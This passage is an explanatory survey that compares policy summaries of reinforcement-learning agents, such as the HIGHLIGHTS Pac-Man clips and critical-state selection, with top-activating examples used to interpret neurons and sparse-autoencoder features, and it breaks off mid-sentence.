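# Explaining Agents and Network Features by Selected Examples: Policy Summaries and Top-Activating Inputs

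## What policy summaries and top-activating examples have in common

A policy summary is a small set of recorded episodes that shows people how a trained agent behaves, so they can judge it before relying on it. Top-activating examples are the inputs, such as sentences or images, that most strongly activate one unit inside a neural network. People use them to work out what the unit responds to. Both methods select a few cases from a large collection, and the reader uses those cases as a guide to the rest.

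Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, made policy summaries for agents that play Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Their algorithm ran an agent through 50 simulated games and kept five short clips. The clips of the best-trained agent showed it escaping ghosts and eating the large power pellets, which temporarily make the ghosts edible. People who had seen only such clips then chose which of two agents should play for them.

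In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers. They looked at one of those numbers, neuron 221 in the last layer. The questions that drove it highest included ones about the meaning of Eric Clapton's song "Angel", Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill" and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The neuron gave quite different impressions on other collections of text, but a reader who saw only these questions would readily conclude that it detects questions about what songs mean.

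### Agents, policies and Q-values

The terms used for agents come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by letting it try actions and collect rewards. At each time step the agent is in a *state*. In Pac-Man, the state is the maze, the remaining pellets, and the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and an action is a move in one of at most four directions. After each action, the agent receives a reward and enters a new state. A *rollout* is a recording of one run of these steps.

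The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to choose actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, π(s) = a, from stochastic policies, which assign each state a probability distribution over actions, π(a|s). In most current agents the policy is a trained neural network, which nobody can read like a set of instructions, so researchers are interested in watching what the agent does.

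Many agents also estimate how good each action would be. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose a ghost stands just to the left of Pac-Man, and the agent's Q-values are 900 for going right and 150 for going left. A great deal hangs on this move. In an empty corridor the two values might be 880 and 870, and it hardly matters which way Pac-Man goes. Amir and Amir turn this difference into a score for the *importance* of a state:

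I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The junction with the ghost scores 750 and the corridor scores 10. Computing the score requires only Q-values, not a neural network. The Pac-Man agents compute their Q-values as a weighted sum of seven features of the game.

### Neurons, activations and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. Each position in that list is a *neuron*, and the number at that position for a given input is the neuron's *activation*. BERT's last layer has 768 neurons for every token (a word or a piece of one). Bolukbasi and colleagues used the 768 activations at a special token that represents the whole sentence. If h(x) is the list of these activations for sentence x, the activation of neuron 221 is the dot product of h(x) with a vector that has a 1 in position 221 and 0 everywhere else.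 The dot product of h(x) with any other vector v gives a score along a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of neurons.

Researchers turned to directions because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes how one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. The leading hypothesis, called *superposition*, is that the network represents more quantities than a layer has neurons by spreading each quantity over several neurons, so each neuron carries parts of many quantities.

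A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give a standard form of it. An encoder takes the activation vector h and computes a longer list of numbers α₁, …, αₘ, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions u₁, …, uₘ plus a constant vector b:

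ĥ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Training adjusts encoder and decoder together, without any labels, to make the following quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

Each direction uᵢ is a *feature*, and αᵢ is its activation. The squared distance penalizes poor reconstruction. The other term penalizes activations, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them above zero. Some versions replace that penalty with a cap. For example, the SAE in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) keeps only the largest activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero.

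If a quantity appears in only a few inputs, the most efficient solution is to give it its own direction, so a feature is more likely than a neuron to respond to one thing, though this is not guaranteed. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal effect on what the model does.

### Five choices

With a number attached to every candidate, a moment of Pac-Man and a question about a song can go through the same procedure. Whoever runs it makes five choices, whether or not they stop to consider each one. (The division is a device for comparison and not a standard scheme of either field.)

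The *pool* is the collection the examples come from. For BERT, the researchers picked a body of text that would be the same for any other model. An agent produces its own pool by acting, so two agents in the same game produce different pools, and an agent that never reaches the far side of the maze leaves no states from there to select.

The *score*, s(x), ranks the members of the pool. For the Pac-Man agent, the score is the importance I(s) defined above, and for a neuron or an SAE feature, it is the activation.

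The *selection rule* picks k examples from the ranking, where k is the budget. Amir and Amir set a budget because people have limited time and attention, and most of a long recording is uninteresting. The simplest rule sorts the pool by score and keeps the top k. Formally, for a pool D it returns a set E of k members such that s(x) ≥ s(y) for every x in E and every y in D outside E. The Pac-Man summaries use k = 5 and add a minimum gap between picks so that the clips do not overlap. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the top ten sentences, or about one in 16,000 for the Quora collection.

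A high-scoring item often means little on its own, so the designer also decides how much *context* to show around it. Amir and Amir point out that one second of video from a self-driving car would tell a viewer almost nothing, so each of their clips shows 40 consecutive states: the 29 before the important state, the state itself, and the ten after it. With SAE features, the scored item is usually a single token, and the context is the text on either side. One setting on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting such features, shows 24 tokens around the point of highest activation. With BERT, the item is a whole sentence, which already includes its context.

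The last choice is the *reader*, who has to form a belief about the remaining cases from the k shown. The procedure doesn't specify how to do this, and readers may differ. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization (2019)* describes a reader who infers the agent's rewards from the clips, then uses those rewards to work out what the agent would do in states the clips don't show. A summary that suits this reader could fail someone who expects the agent to repeat in a new state whatever it did in the most similar clip.

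| Choice | Agent: Pac-Man player of Amir and Amir | Neuron: last layer of BERT in Bolukbasi and colleagues | SAE feature: a setting on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | States the agent reaches in 50 simulated games | Sentences from one collection, such as 164,246 Quora questions | Texts run through the language model |
| Score s(x) | Gap between highest and lowest Q-value | The neuron's activation on the sentence | The feature's activation on a token |
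| Selection rule and budget | Five highest, with a minimum gap of 50 states | Ten highest | Texts with the highest activations |
| Context | A clip of 40 states | The whole sentence | 24 tokens around the peak |
| Reader | Crowdworkers who choose between two agents | Two annotators who look for a shared pattern | A language model that writes a short description |

### Where the two methods differ

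A policy summary must represent everything one agent does. If none of the five clips shows Pac-Man cornered, the viewer has no direct evidence about that situation. A list of top-activating sentences covers only one unit, but there are a great many units. Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated 25 randomly chosen neurons out of the 768 in the layer. SAEs yield hundreds of thousands of features per layer, according to the LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2*. No team of people will read ten texts for each feature, so the reader in the last column of the table is a language model, and the quality of machine-written descriptions matters much more for features than for agents.

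The scores also measure different things. The Q-value gap estimates how much reward the agent would lose by making a wrong move in a given state. The estimate is the agent's own, and Amir and Amir concede that a badly trained agent may not give high scores to the states a person would care about. An activation measures only the unit's own response. Neuron 221 can respond strongly to a question about a song even if the rest of the model doesn't use that response, and the list of top sentences would be the same either way. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers have to intervene, for instance by *clamping* it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected.

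A clip shows the viewer states paired with the agent's actions, which is a sample of the policy the viewer is trying to learn. A top-activating sentence comes with only a number, the neuron's activation, which is high for every sentence on the list because the sentences were selected for it. The list contains no sentences with low activation, so the reader has nothing to check a guess about the neuron against.

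Seeing an agent's action may not show what caused it. Ahmed and colleagues describe a robot arm whose gripper closes short of a bowl. An observer can see the mistake but cannot tell whether it came from a wrong estimate of the bowl's position or a decision to close too early.

### Two literatures

Policy summaries belong to explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières lists 13 works in that field that summarize a policy by sequences of states and actions, and eight that use single critical states. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, considered explanations of an agent's long-term behavior important and under-studied. Top-activating examples are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic interpretability began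 with vision models, published much of its early research on blogs and forums, and developed apart from other interpretability work. Barez and colleagues add that even the study of network internals began separately in language processing and computer vision.

The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) treats several kinds of explanation by example together. It covers prototypes, which are samples chosen to represent a dataset or a class, and mentions feature visualization, which generates images that maximize a model's prediction for a class.

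Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, come closest to joining the two lines of work explicitly. They took activation maximization, a technique from image recognition that synthesizes an input to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible, and applied it to game-playing agents, which they had not found done before. One of their targets was the difference between an agent's highest and lowest Q-value, smoothed so that it could be optimized. This is essentially the importance score of the Pac-Man summaries, but the method generates new states instead of selecting from existing ones. Applied directly, the image techniques produced pictures that looked nothing like valid game screens, so Rupprecht and colleagues first trained a generative model on 10,000 recorded frames and searched within the images it could produce.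 Saulières classifies the result with the critical-state summaries.

More recent work applies SAEs to agents, so the pool is an agent's states and the score is a feature's activation. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as useful if it fires on a small, coherent set of the agent's decisions and helps reconstruct the policy's internal state. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* works in the opposite direction, first picking out key moments from a robot's motion without using the SAE, then using those moments to propose which features to examine more closely.

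## Choosing states to summarize an agent

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm behind the Pac-Man clips, selects them while the agent is playing, so it never stores a complete recording to rank afterwards. Amir and Amir designed it this way to save memory and computing time, and to let a developer run it during the agent's training without added overhead.

### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The algorithm keeps two things in memory. One is a buffer holding the last 40 pairs of state and action. The other is a list of up to five clips, each stored with the importance of the state that earned it a place. The list is a *priority queue*, a data structure that always has its lowest-ranked item ready for removal. Each time step of a simulated game goes as follows:

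1. The agent chooses an action by its policy, and the new pair enters the buffer. If the buffer is full, the oldest pair drops out.
2. The algorithm computes the importance I(s) of the current state from its highest and lowest Q-values.
3. If the list has fewer than five clips, s gets a place. If the list is full, s gets a place only if I(s) exceeds the lowest importance on the list, and the clip with that importance drops out.
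4. Ten steps after s gets its place, the algorithm copies the buffer into the list as the clip for s.
5. For 50 steps after s gets its place, no other state can enter the list.

After 50 games, whatever is on the list becomes the summary.

The waiting period can make the algorithm skip a more important state. For example, if a state with importance 300 enters the list at step 200, a state with importance 700 at step 220 comes too soon to be added. The list therefore only approximates the five most important states that lie far enough apart. Amir and Amir note that the algorithm would also work offline, and an offline version could rank the whole recording before choosing.

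The importance score is older than policy summaries. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996, and researchers had used it to decide when a teaching agent should advise a student agent.

### Keeping the clips different from each other

If the most important moments in a game are all alike, HIGHLIGHTS fills the summary with near-copies. In Pac-Man, narrow escapes from ghosts could take all five places. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that changes the third step. For each new state s, it finds the most similar state s′ already in the summary and compares I(s) only with I(s′). The clip of s replaces the clip of s′ if I(s) is higher; otherwise the summary doesn't change.

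Suppose the lowest-ranked clip on a full list shows Pac-Man eating a power pellet, with importance 300, and another clip shows an escape, with importance 750. If a new escape has importance 700, the basic algorithm replaces the pellet clip with it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with the old one and keeps both existing clips because the new escape is less important.

The variant requires a measure of similarity between states. Amir and Amir suggest Euclidean distance for states described by lists of feature values. Neither version shows how often the agent meets each kind of situation. Some participants in the experiments justified their choice of agent by a single event in a clip, so Amir and Amir conclude that summaries should also reflect how likely each state is, to keep people from giving one event too much or too little weight.

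### Whether the clips help people choose an agent

To test the summaries on agents of known quality, Amir and Amir trained one Pac-Man agent for 200 games, one for 400 and one for 2,000. These agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the game score hidden, and picked the agent they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

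The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler ways of choosing five clips. One took the first clips of the agent's run, as if the viewer had watched until time ran out. The other drew clips at random, which favors situations the agent meets often. People chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with the first clips (odds ratio 12.09) or random clips (odds ratio 2.38).

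The odds of a correct choice are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If half the choices were correct with the simpler method, an odds ratio of 12.09 would mean about 92 percent were correct with HIGHLIGHTS, and a ratio of 2.38 would mean about 70 percent.

The larger figure is partly due to a poor baseline. First-seen clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early in its games, since participants often described it as risky. Random clips are a fairer baseline, and the advantage over them was statistically significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

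A second experiment, with 48 new participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV beat HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, with an odds ratio of 4.2. Amir and Amir found no significant difference between the two on the other two comparisons. Diversity may have helped because the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent included a clip in which ghosts caught Pac-Man, which participants often mentioned in their explanations. Both algorithms beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and this time the advantage held for all three pairs of agents.

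People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants comparing the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games were significantly more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

These results concern three agents in one game, and they measure only whether a person can pick the better of two. Amir and Amir suggest that states in which the two agents would act differently might serve even better for that purpose. Someone supervising an agent has the harder task of anticipating what it will do in a particular situation.

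### When only one action is bad

The importance score depends only on the best and worst actions. Amir and Amir acknowledge that this may make little sense when an agent has many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one.

A Pac-Man agent might reach two crossroads, each with four exits. At the first, a ghost blocks one exit, and the agent's Q-values are 120, 115, 20 and 118. At the second, ghosts block three exits, and the Q-values are 60, 20, 20 and 20. The table lists scores for both crossroads under three measures.

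| Score | One ghost (120, 115, 20, 118) | Three ghosts (60, 20, 20, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 100 | 40 |
| Best minus second best | 2 | 40 |
| Best minus mean | 26.75 | 30 |

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by the value of its best action minus that of its worst, which ranks the one-ghost crossroads far above the three-ghost one. But an agent at the one-ghost crossroads could take any of three exits and lose at most 5 points, whereas with three ghosts every exit but the best loses 40. The other two scores rank the three-ghost crossroads higher.

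Each score measures the loss from a different kind of mistake. Best minus worst is the loss from the worst possible move, best minus second best is the loss from the smallest possible error, and best minus mean is the average loss from moving at random. An agent moving at random at the one-ghost crossroads runs into the ghost a quarter of the time, so the best-minus-mean score there is still almost as high as at the other crossroads.

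Best minus second best can miss an important state when two actions tie for best. If the Q-values are 100, 100, 0 and 0, the score is zero even though half of the actions are far worse than the others. Best minus mean gives 50. It also handles large numbers of actions better than best minus worst does. If an agent has 200 actions, 199 with a Q-value of 120 and one with a Q-value of 20, best minus worst is still 100, while best minus mean falls to 0.5.

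Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use best minus mean to define what they call *critical states*. A state is critical if the difference exceeds a threshold t:

max over a of Q(s, a) − mean over a of Q(s, a) > t

They also give a definition that needs no Q-values. It uses the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions:

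H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here a state is critical if the entropy of the policy's action distribution in that state is below a threshold. A policy that chooses evenly among the three good exits at the one-ghost crossroads has entropy log 3, or about 1.10, there. If it always takes the single safe exit at the three-ghost crossroads, its entropy there is zero.

The entropy definition depends on how the agent was trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward an agent for varying its choices, so it may always choose the exit worth 120, which gives both crossroads zero entropy. Huang and colleagues avoided this by training their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, a method that rewards a policy for acting randomly as well as for doing the task well. They still found the Q-value definition more reliable, because a policy can sometimes raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.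 For example, if the simulator caps extreme steering commands, the policy can spread its choices over many commands that all have the same effect.

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) also object that best minus worst overrates states in which several actions are good. They multiply the score by a second factor, for which they tried several formulas. One uses entropy to measure how decisive the policy is. Another measures closeness to the goal by dividing V(s), the total reward the agent expects from state s onward, by V at the goal.

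They collected runs throughout training, ranked them by their average combined score, and looked at the top five. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the top five under best minus worst earned 117 points on average and ran to the time limit of 1,000 steps. With closeness to the goal as the factor, the top five averaged 207 points and 319 steps. The decisiveness factor, which addresses the objection most directly, raised the average score only to 121. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, closeness to the goal shortened the average run from 70.0 steps to 68.8.

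This is evidence that the new score finds successful runs, but it doesn't show that the score ranks states better. If V(s) equals the best Q-value, the factor multiplies the score of the one-ghost crossroads by 120 and that of the other crossroads by 60. The one-ghost crossroads is then rated five times as important, up from two and a half times. A factor based on expected reward also favors runs that go well, which suits a person who wants to see an agent at its best but could hide failures from someone deciding whether to deploy it. Clifford F and colleagues add that their ranking offers less insight when all the runs come from a fully trained agent, since most of those runs are nearly identical in quality.

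### Critical states and when to take control

Huang and colleagues wanted people to use critical states to decide whether to deploy a robot and when to take control from it. A person who knows the task can compare the situations she considers critical with those the robot treats as critical. She may find that the robot treats a harmless situation as critical, that it seems not to treat a dangerous one as critical, or that it treats a dangerous one as critical but takes the wrong action.

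In a first study, 72 people judged agents playing Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Huang and colleagues constructed the sets of critical states by hand, so that each contained at most one error. Only a wrong action clearly lowered people's trust. A missing critical state did not significantly change how people rated the agent, although those who saw such a set tended to take control somewhat more often. This makes sense, because a viewer can notice a missing state only by guessing which other situations the agent considers critical. Almost half of the people who saw a faultless set still chose to take control in a situation similar to one they had just watched the agent handle correctly.

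The second study used real trained policies, which drove a simulated car on a highway. To choose what to show, Huang and colleagues did the following for each policy:

1. They recorded 10,000 time steps of driving.
2. They kept the 10 percent of states with the highest criticality.
3. They grouped these states into ten clusters by similarity, measured on the output of the policy network's last hidden layer.
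4. They showed the most critical state from each cluster.

Clustering has the same purpose here as the similarity check in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, but it measures similarity by the network's internal representation. Two states that look alike to a person could therefore be in different clusters.

One policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed on average once every 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed once every 640, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty participants saw either the ten critical states of each policy, ten random states, or a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new traffic situations.

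People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one. People in the other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Seeing critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy than seeing the recording or the random states did. So critical states helped people tell the policies apart, but also made them more willing to rely on the weaker one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much they would otherwise have interfered without good reason.

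### Choosing examples for a particular reader

The methods so far score each state separately and assume that important states will be informative. Another approach models how a viewer would infer the agent's policy from a summary, and chooses the summary that lets the model predict the agent's actions most accurately.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* states this as an optimization problem. From all recorded state-action pairs, choose a set T of size k to maximize

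ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π* is the agent's actual policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that a reader with model M would reconstruct from T, and ρ measures how similar the two are. The score belongs to the set as a whole. A second clip that supports the same inference as the first adds nothing, so a summary chosen this way needs no separate rule for diversity.

One candidate for M is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backward from actions to the rewards that would make them sensible. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) applies this to self-driving cars. A car's objective is a weighted sum of features such as progress and distance from other cars, and the viewer has to infer the weights. Seeing a car change into an empty lane tells the viewer little about the weights, because cautious and aggressive cars would both do this. If the car speeds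 up and cuts in front of another car, the viewer learns that it puts progress ahead of keeping its distance.

People can't distinguish the best possible drive from one that is slightly worse, so they can't rule out every set of weights under which the observed drive is not the best, as a perfectly logical viewer would. The 2017 study therefore tested six looser models of the viewer. In some, the viewer keeps any weights whose ideal drive lies within a distance τ of the observed one. In others, the probability of a set of weights is reduced by a factor of e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the two drives and λ controls how quickly the probability falls as d grows. Distance could be measured by reward, by the car's path, or by overall strategy, such as merging ahead of a car or behind it. The algorithm then selected up to ten traffic situations one at a time, always choosing the one that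 most increased the modeled viewer's belief in the correct weights.

Examples chosen using one of the forgiving viewer models helped people predict the car's behavior significantly better than examples chosen for the perfectly logical viewer. The other forgiving models did about as well as the logical one. People also did better when the examples covered all the car's strategies, showing it brake and merge behind as well as cut in. Combining a forgiving model with a requirement to cover every strategy worked best, which suggests that the viewer models alone did not capture everything people needed.

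M could also be *imitation*, in which the reader expects the same action in similar states. Suppose an agent at a fork takes a path across a blue tile instead of one across a red tile. A reader who infers rewards concludes that blue is worth at least as much as red and can apply this anywhere on the map, whereas a reader who imitates learns only what the agent does at similar forks.

*Exploring Computational User Models* has a selection method for each kind of reader. For a reader who infers rewards, each action shown rules out some possible rewards, so an algorithm looks for the smallest set of clips that rules out as much as the whole policy would. For a reader who imitates the agent, the method repeatedly adds the state-action pair that leaves the fewest wrong predictions of the agent's actions in the remaining states.

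Summaries were usually much less useful to a kind of reader they weren't made for. One test used a 9-by-9 grid of colored tiles, where each color had its own reward. Given 24-state summaries made for them, the simulated imitator correctly predicted 63 percent of the agent's actions in the remaining states, and the simulated reward-inferring reader predicted 91 percent. Both scored below 25 percent with each other's summaries. In a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent decides which of two drugs to give, the readers scored 89 and 91 percent with their own summaries and 44 and 76 percent with each other's.

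*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found in related simulations that mismatches are not always so harmful. It used the same three kinds of domain, including a small Pac-Man maze. In Pac-Man and HIV treatment, some summaries remained fairly useful to a reader other than the one they were designed for. In Pac-Man, for example, two-step clips suited the imitator better than longer ones, even though the selection method had assumed a reader who infers rewards. In the colored grid, no summary remained useful when the reader was changed.

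Real readers were less predictable. In the human study in *Exploring Computational User Models*, 147 people each saw one summary, predicted the agent's action in nine new states, and then described how they had decided.

In the HIV task, 78 percent of participants described imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one person described reasoning about the purpose of the treatment. Participants predicted correctly 45 percent of the time with the summary designed for imitators and 33 percent of the time with the one designed for reward inference. Random guessing would have given 25 percent. Matching the summary to the reader helped, although even the better group was wrong more than half the time.

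On the colored grid, the choice of summary made almost no difference, with 38 and 37 percent correct. Accuracy varied more with how people said they reasoned. Those who described inferring the agent's goals got 66 percent right, compared with 27 percent for those who described imitation. These groups had only 20 and 11 people, and participants were not assigned to them, so the people who inferred goals may have been better at the task anyway.

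Participants also relied on information that the models ignored. Some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that only tile colors mattered. In the HIV task, some compared the shapes of the bar charts. A selection method that is optimal for its modeled reader can still serve a real person poorly, and in both tasks people did worse than a well-matched model. The study suggests involving people directly in the selection, since their strategies differed even within one task.

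### Searching for revealing starting points

HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-state method can select only from situations the agent reaches, and an agent that always starts from the same place may never reach the ones it handles badly. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) address this in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* by searching for the starting states that lead to the most revealing behavior.

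REACT is an evolutionary algorithm. It begins with ten random starting positions, each written as a string of bits, and records what the agent does from each. It then makes new positions by flipping single bits or combining parts of two strings. After testing the new positions, it keeps the ten with the highest fitness and repeats this for 40 rounds. The set is small so that a person can watch all of it.

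Fitness depends on how a run differs from the others in the set, in three respects:

- *Global diversity* is the distance between the run's path and the closest other path.
- *Local diversity* is the share of all positions that the agent visits during the run.
- *Certainty* is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took.

The algorithm scores each run by adding the first quantity to the run's distance from its nearest neighbor on the other two. The summary can therefore include runs in which the agent is unusually uncertain or unusually confident. The method does not need Q-values.

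Altmann and colleagues first tested REACT on an agent that had learned to reach a target on an open grid, always from the same starting position. They stopped its training early so that it would still make mistakes. From some starting positions, the agent stood still. REACT uncovered this behavior, but randomly chosen starting positions did not always reveal it.

They judged the sets of runs by computed measures, mainly *fidelity*, which is roughly the average difference between each run's total reward and the set's average, with longer runs counting more. On the open grid, REACT's fidelity was about 0.75, compared with 0.35 for random starting positions. On a grid with holes that end the game, it was more than 2, compared with about 1.5.

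A high value means that the runs end in noticeably different ways, not that a person who watches them could predict the agent's next move. The HIV study shows that a computed score can be a poor guide to how well people predict.

For a robot arm that had to reach a target, REACT's advantage over random starting positions depended on how well the agent was trained. After 50,000 training steps, REACT scored about 0.8 and random positions scored 0.1. After 100,000 steps, REACT did no better than random positions, and a search that aimed directly at high fidelity did best. By 150,000 steps, the arm succeeded from a wide range of positions, and both REACT and random positions scored around 0.17. A low score can therefore mean either that the search missed the interesting cases or that the agent behaves so consistently that there are few to find.

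## Choosing inputs to explain a neuron or feature

To explain a neuron or SAE feature, a researcher first has to supply a pool of inputs, since the unit doesn't produce one as an agent does. The pool is usually a large body of text for a language model or a large set of photographs for a vision model. Although the unit's activation provides a ready-made score, the rest of the procedure involves about as many decisions as HIGHLIGHTS does.

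### From a corpus to a short list

For a language model, the procedure usually goes like this:

1. Cut the corpus into items, such as passages of a fixed length.
2. Run the model on each item and record the unit's activation at every token.
3. Give each item a single score, usually the highest activation of any token in it.
4. Remove duplicates.
5. Keep the k items with the highest scores.
6. Mark the tokens on which the unit was active.
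7. Cut away text that lies far from the most active token.

Many vision models divide a picture into small squares called *patches*, which take the place of tokens. The reader then sees the picture with the most active patches highlighted.

The third step reduces a unit's activations on each passage to one number, such as the maximum or the average, and discards the rest. Suppose the activations on eight tokens of one passage are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while on another passage they alternate between 3 and 4. The first passage ranks higher by maximum, 9 to 4, but the second ranks higher by average, 3.5 to about 1.1. Taking the maximum favors passages in which the unit responds sharply to a single word. In experiments on image networks, researchers often average over the whole image, which favors patterns that fill the frame.

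Removing duplicates has the same purpose as the similarity check in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Web text is full of repeated material such as license notices and cookie warnings. If a feature responds strongly to one phrase in a license notice, copies of that notice could fill the list, and the reader would learn about one document instead of ten.

### Settings in two recent pipelines

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe SAE features, which required reliable examples for tens of thousands of features. It used the examples Neuronpedia had already stored for each feature rather than running a new corpus, so that earlier selection limited the choice of examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) started from raw text to test how much such selection choices affect the results.

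| Setting | Meng and colleagues | van der Ben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Examples stored on Neuronpedia | 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, mainly from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text |
| Features considered | Those that already have a description | A random sample, keeping those whose activation exceeds a threshold somewhere in the pool |
| Examples kept | Up to 12 | Up to 10 |
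| Context | Up to 18 tokens on either side of the peak | The whole 32-token sequence |
| Marks | The peak token, and every stretch of text at 60 percent of the peak or more | The activating tokens |

The marks can matter more than the text around them. One feature that Meng and colleagues examined responds to "gu" at the start of a word, as in "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". Someone who read these passages without marks would look for a shared topic and find none.

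The 60 percent threshold is relative to each example's peak activation. In a snippet that peaks at 40, a token with an activation of 20 stays unmarked, while in a snippet that peaks at 25, a token with an activation of 16 gets a mark. The threshold also hides weaker responses that may be meaningful. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. It counted a feature as "on" when its activation exceeded some fraction of its maximum over the whole dataset, and tried fractions from 0 to 0.9. Features usually matched facts about the board best when the fraction was 0, 0.1 or 0.2, so a cutoff of 60 percent would have treated many useful responses as "off".

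The context window may also fail to show what caused the activation. Most language models process text from left to right, so later tokens can't influence the activation at an earlier one. Meng and colleagues show 36 tokens around a peak, but the 18 after it only help the reader understand the passage. The cause may also come before the window begins. For example, one chess feature detects that the player to move has a knight on the square f3, and the knight may have arrived there many moves earlier. A short extract from the list of moves would not show this, so Karvonen and colleagues drew the board instead.

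When sequences are 32 tokens long, the reader can see the model's entire input, but a feature that needs a longer passage will never activate.

The pool can also be too small to fill the list. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 features of an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small language model. On the Pile, 258 of them exceeded the threshold at least once, but only 143 did so in at least ten sequences. For almost half of the active features, the "top ten" contained fewer than ten examples. The threshold was 0.1 for Pythia and 100 for the larger Apertus-8B, whose activations are on a different scale.

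### How much the settings matter

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether such choices affect conclusions about features. They had one language model describe each feature from its examples and a second score the description. In the simulation test, the second model used the description to predict activations, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values.

Van der Ben and colleagues repeated this with different examples, drawing ten at random from each feature's top 100 sequences. They measured consistency with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score from one draw to the next. The simulation scores had values of −0.02 for Pythia and −0.05 for Apertus, so a feature's score on one draw gave no indication of its score on another,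 even though all the examples came from the top one percent of the pool. When they changed only the wording of the descriptions, the values were 0.86 and 0.93.

Part of this instability may come from the test rather than the descriptions, because a new draw may change the scored texts as well as the examples. Rewording a description doesn't change those texts. The descriptions also stayed similar across draws, which suggests that the scoring contributes to the instability. Whatever the cause, a reader can't treat a score from a single draw as a property of the feature.

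Changing the corpus had a similar effect. Scores should differ between GitHub and Wikipedia for a feature that responds only to program code, but they also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 no more than expected by chance. Average scores over all features changed much less, so they barely reflected this disagreement.

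Van der Ben and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the name, size and domain of the corpus, the number of examples and how they chose them, the number of independent draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. Readers can't learn any of these details from the phrase "top-activating examples" alone.

### A feature's activation as its own score

The examples for an SAE feature depend on how the encoder computes its activation from the network's activation vector h. In the standard form used by Karvonen and colleagues, the activation of feature i is

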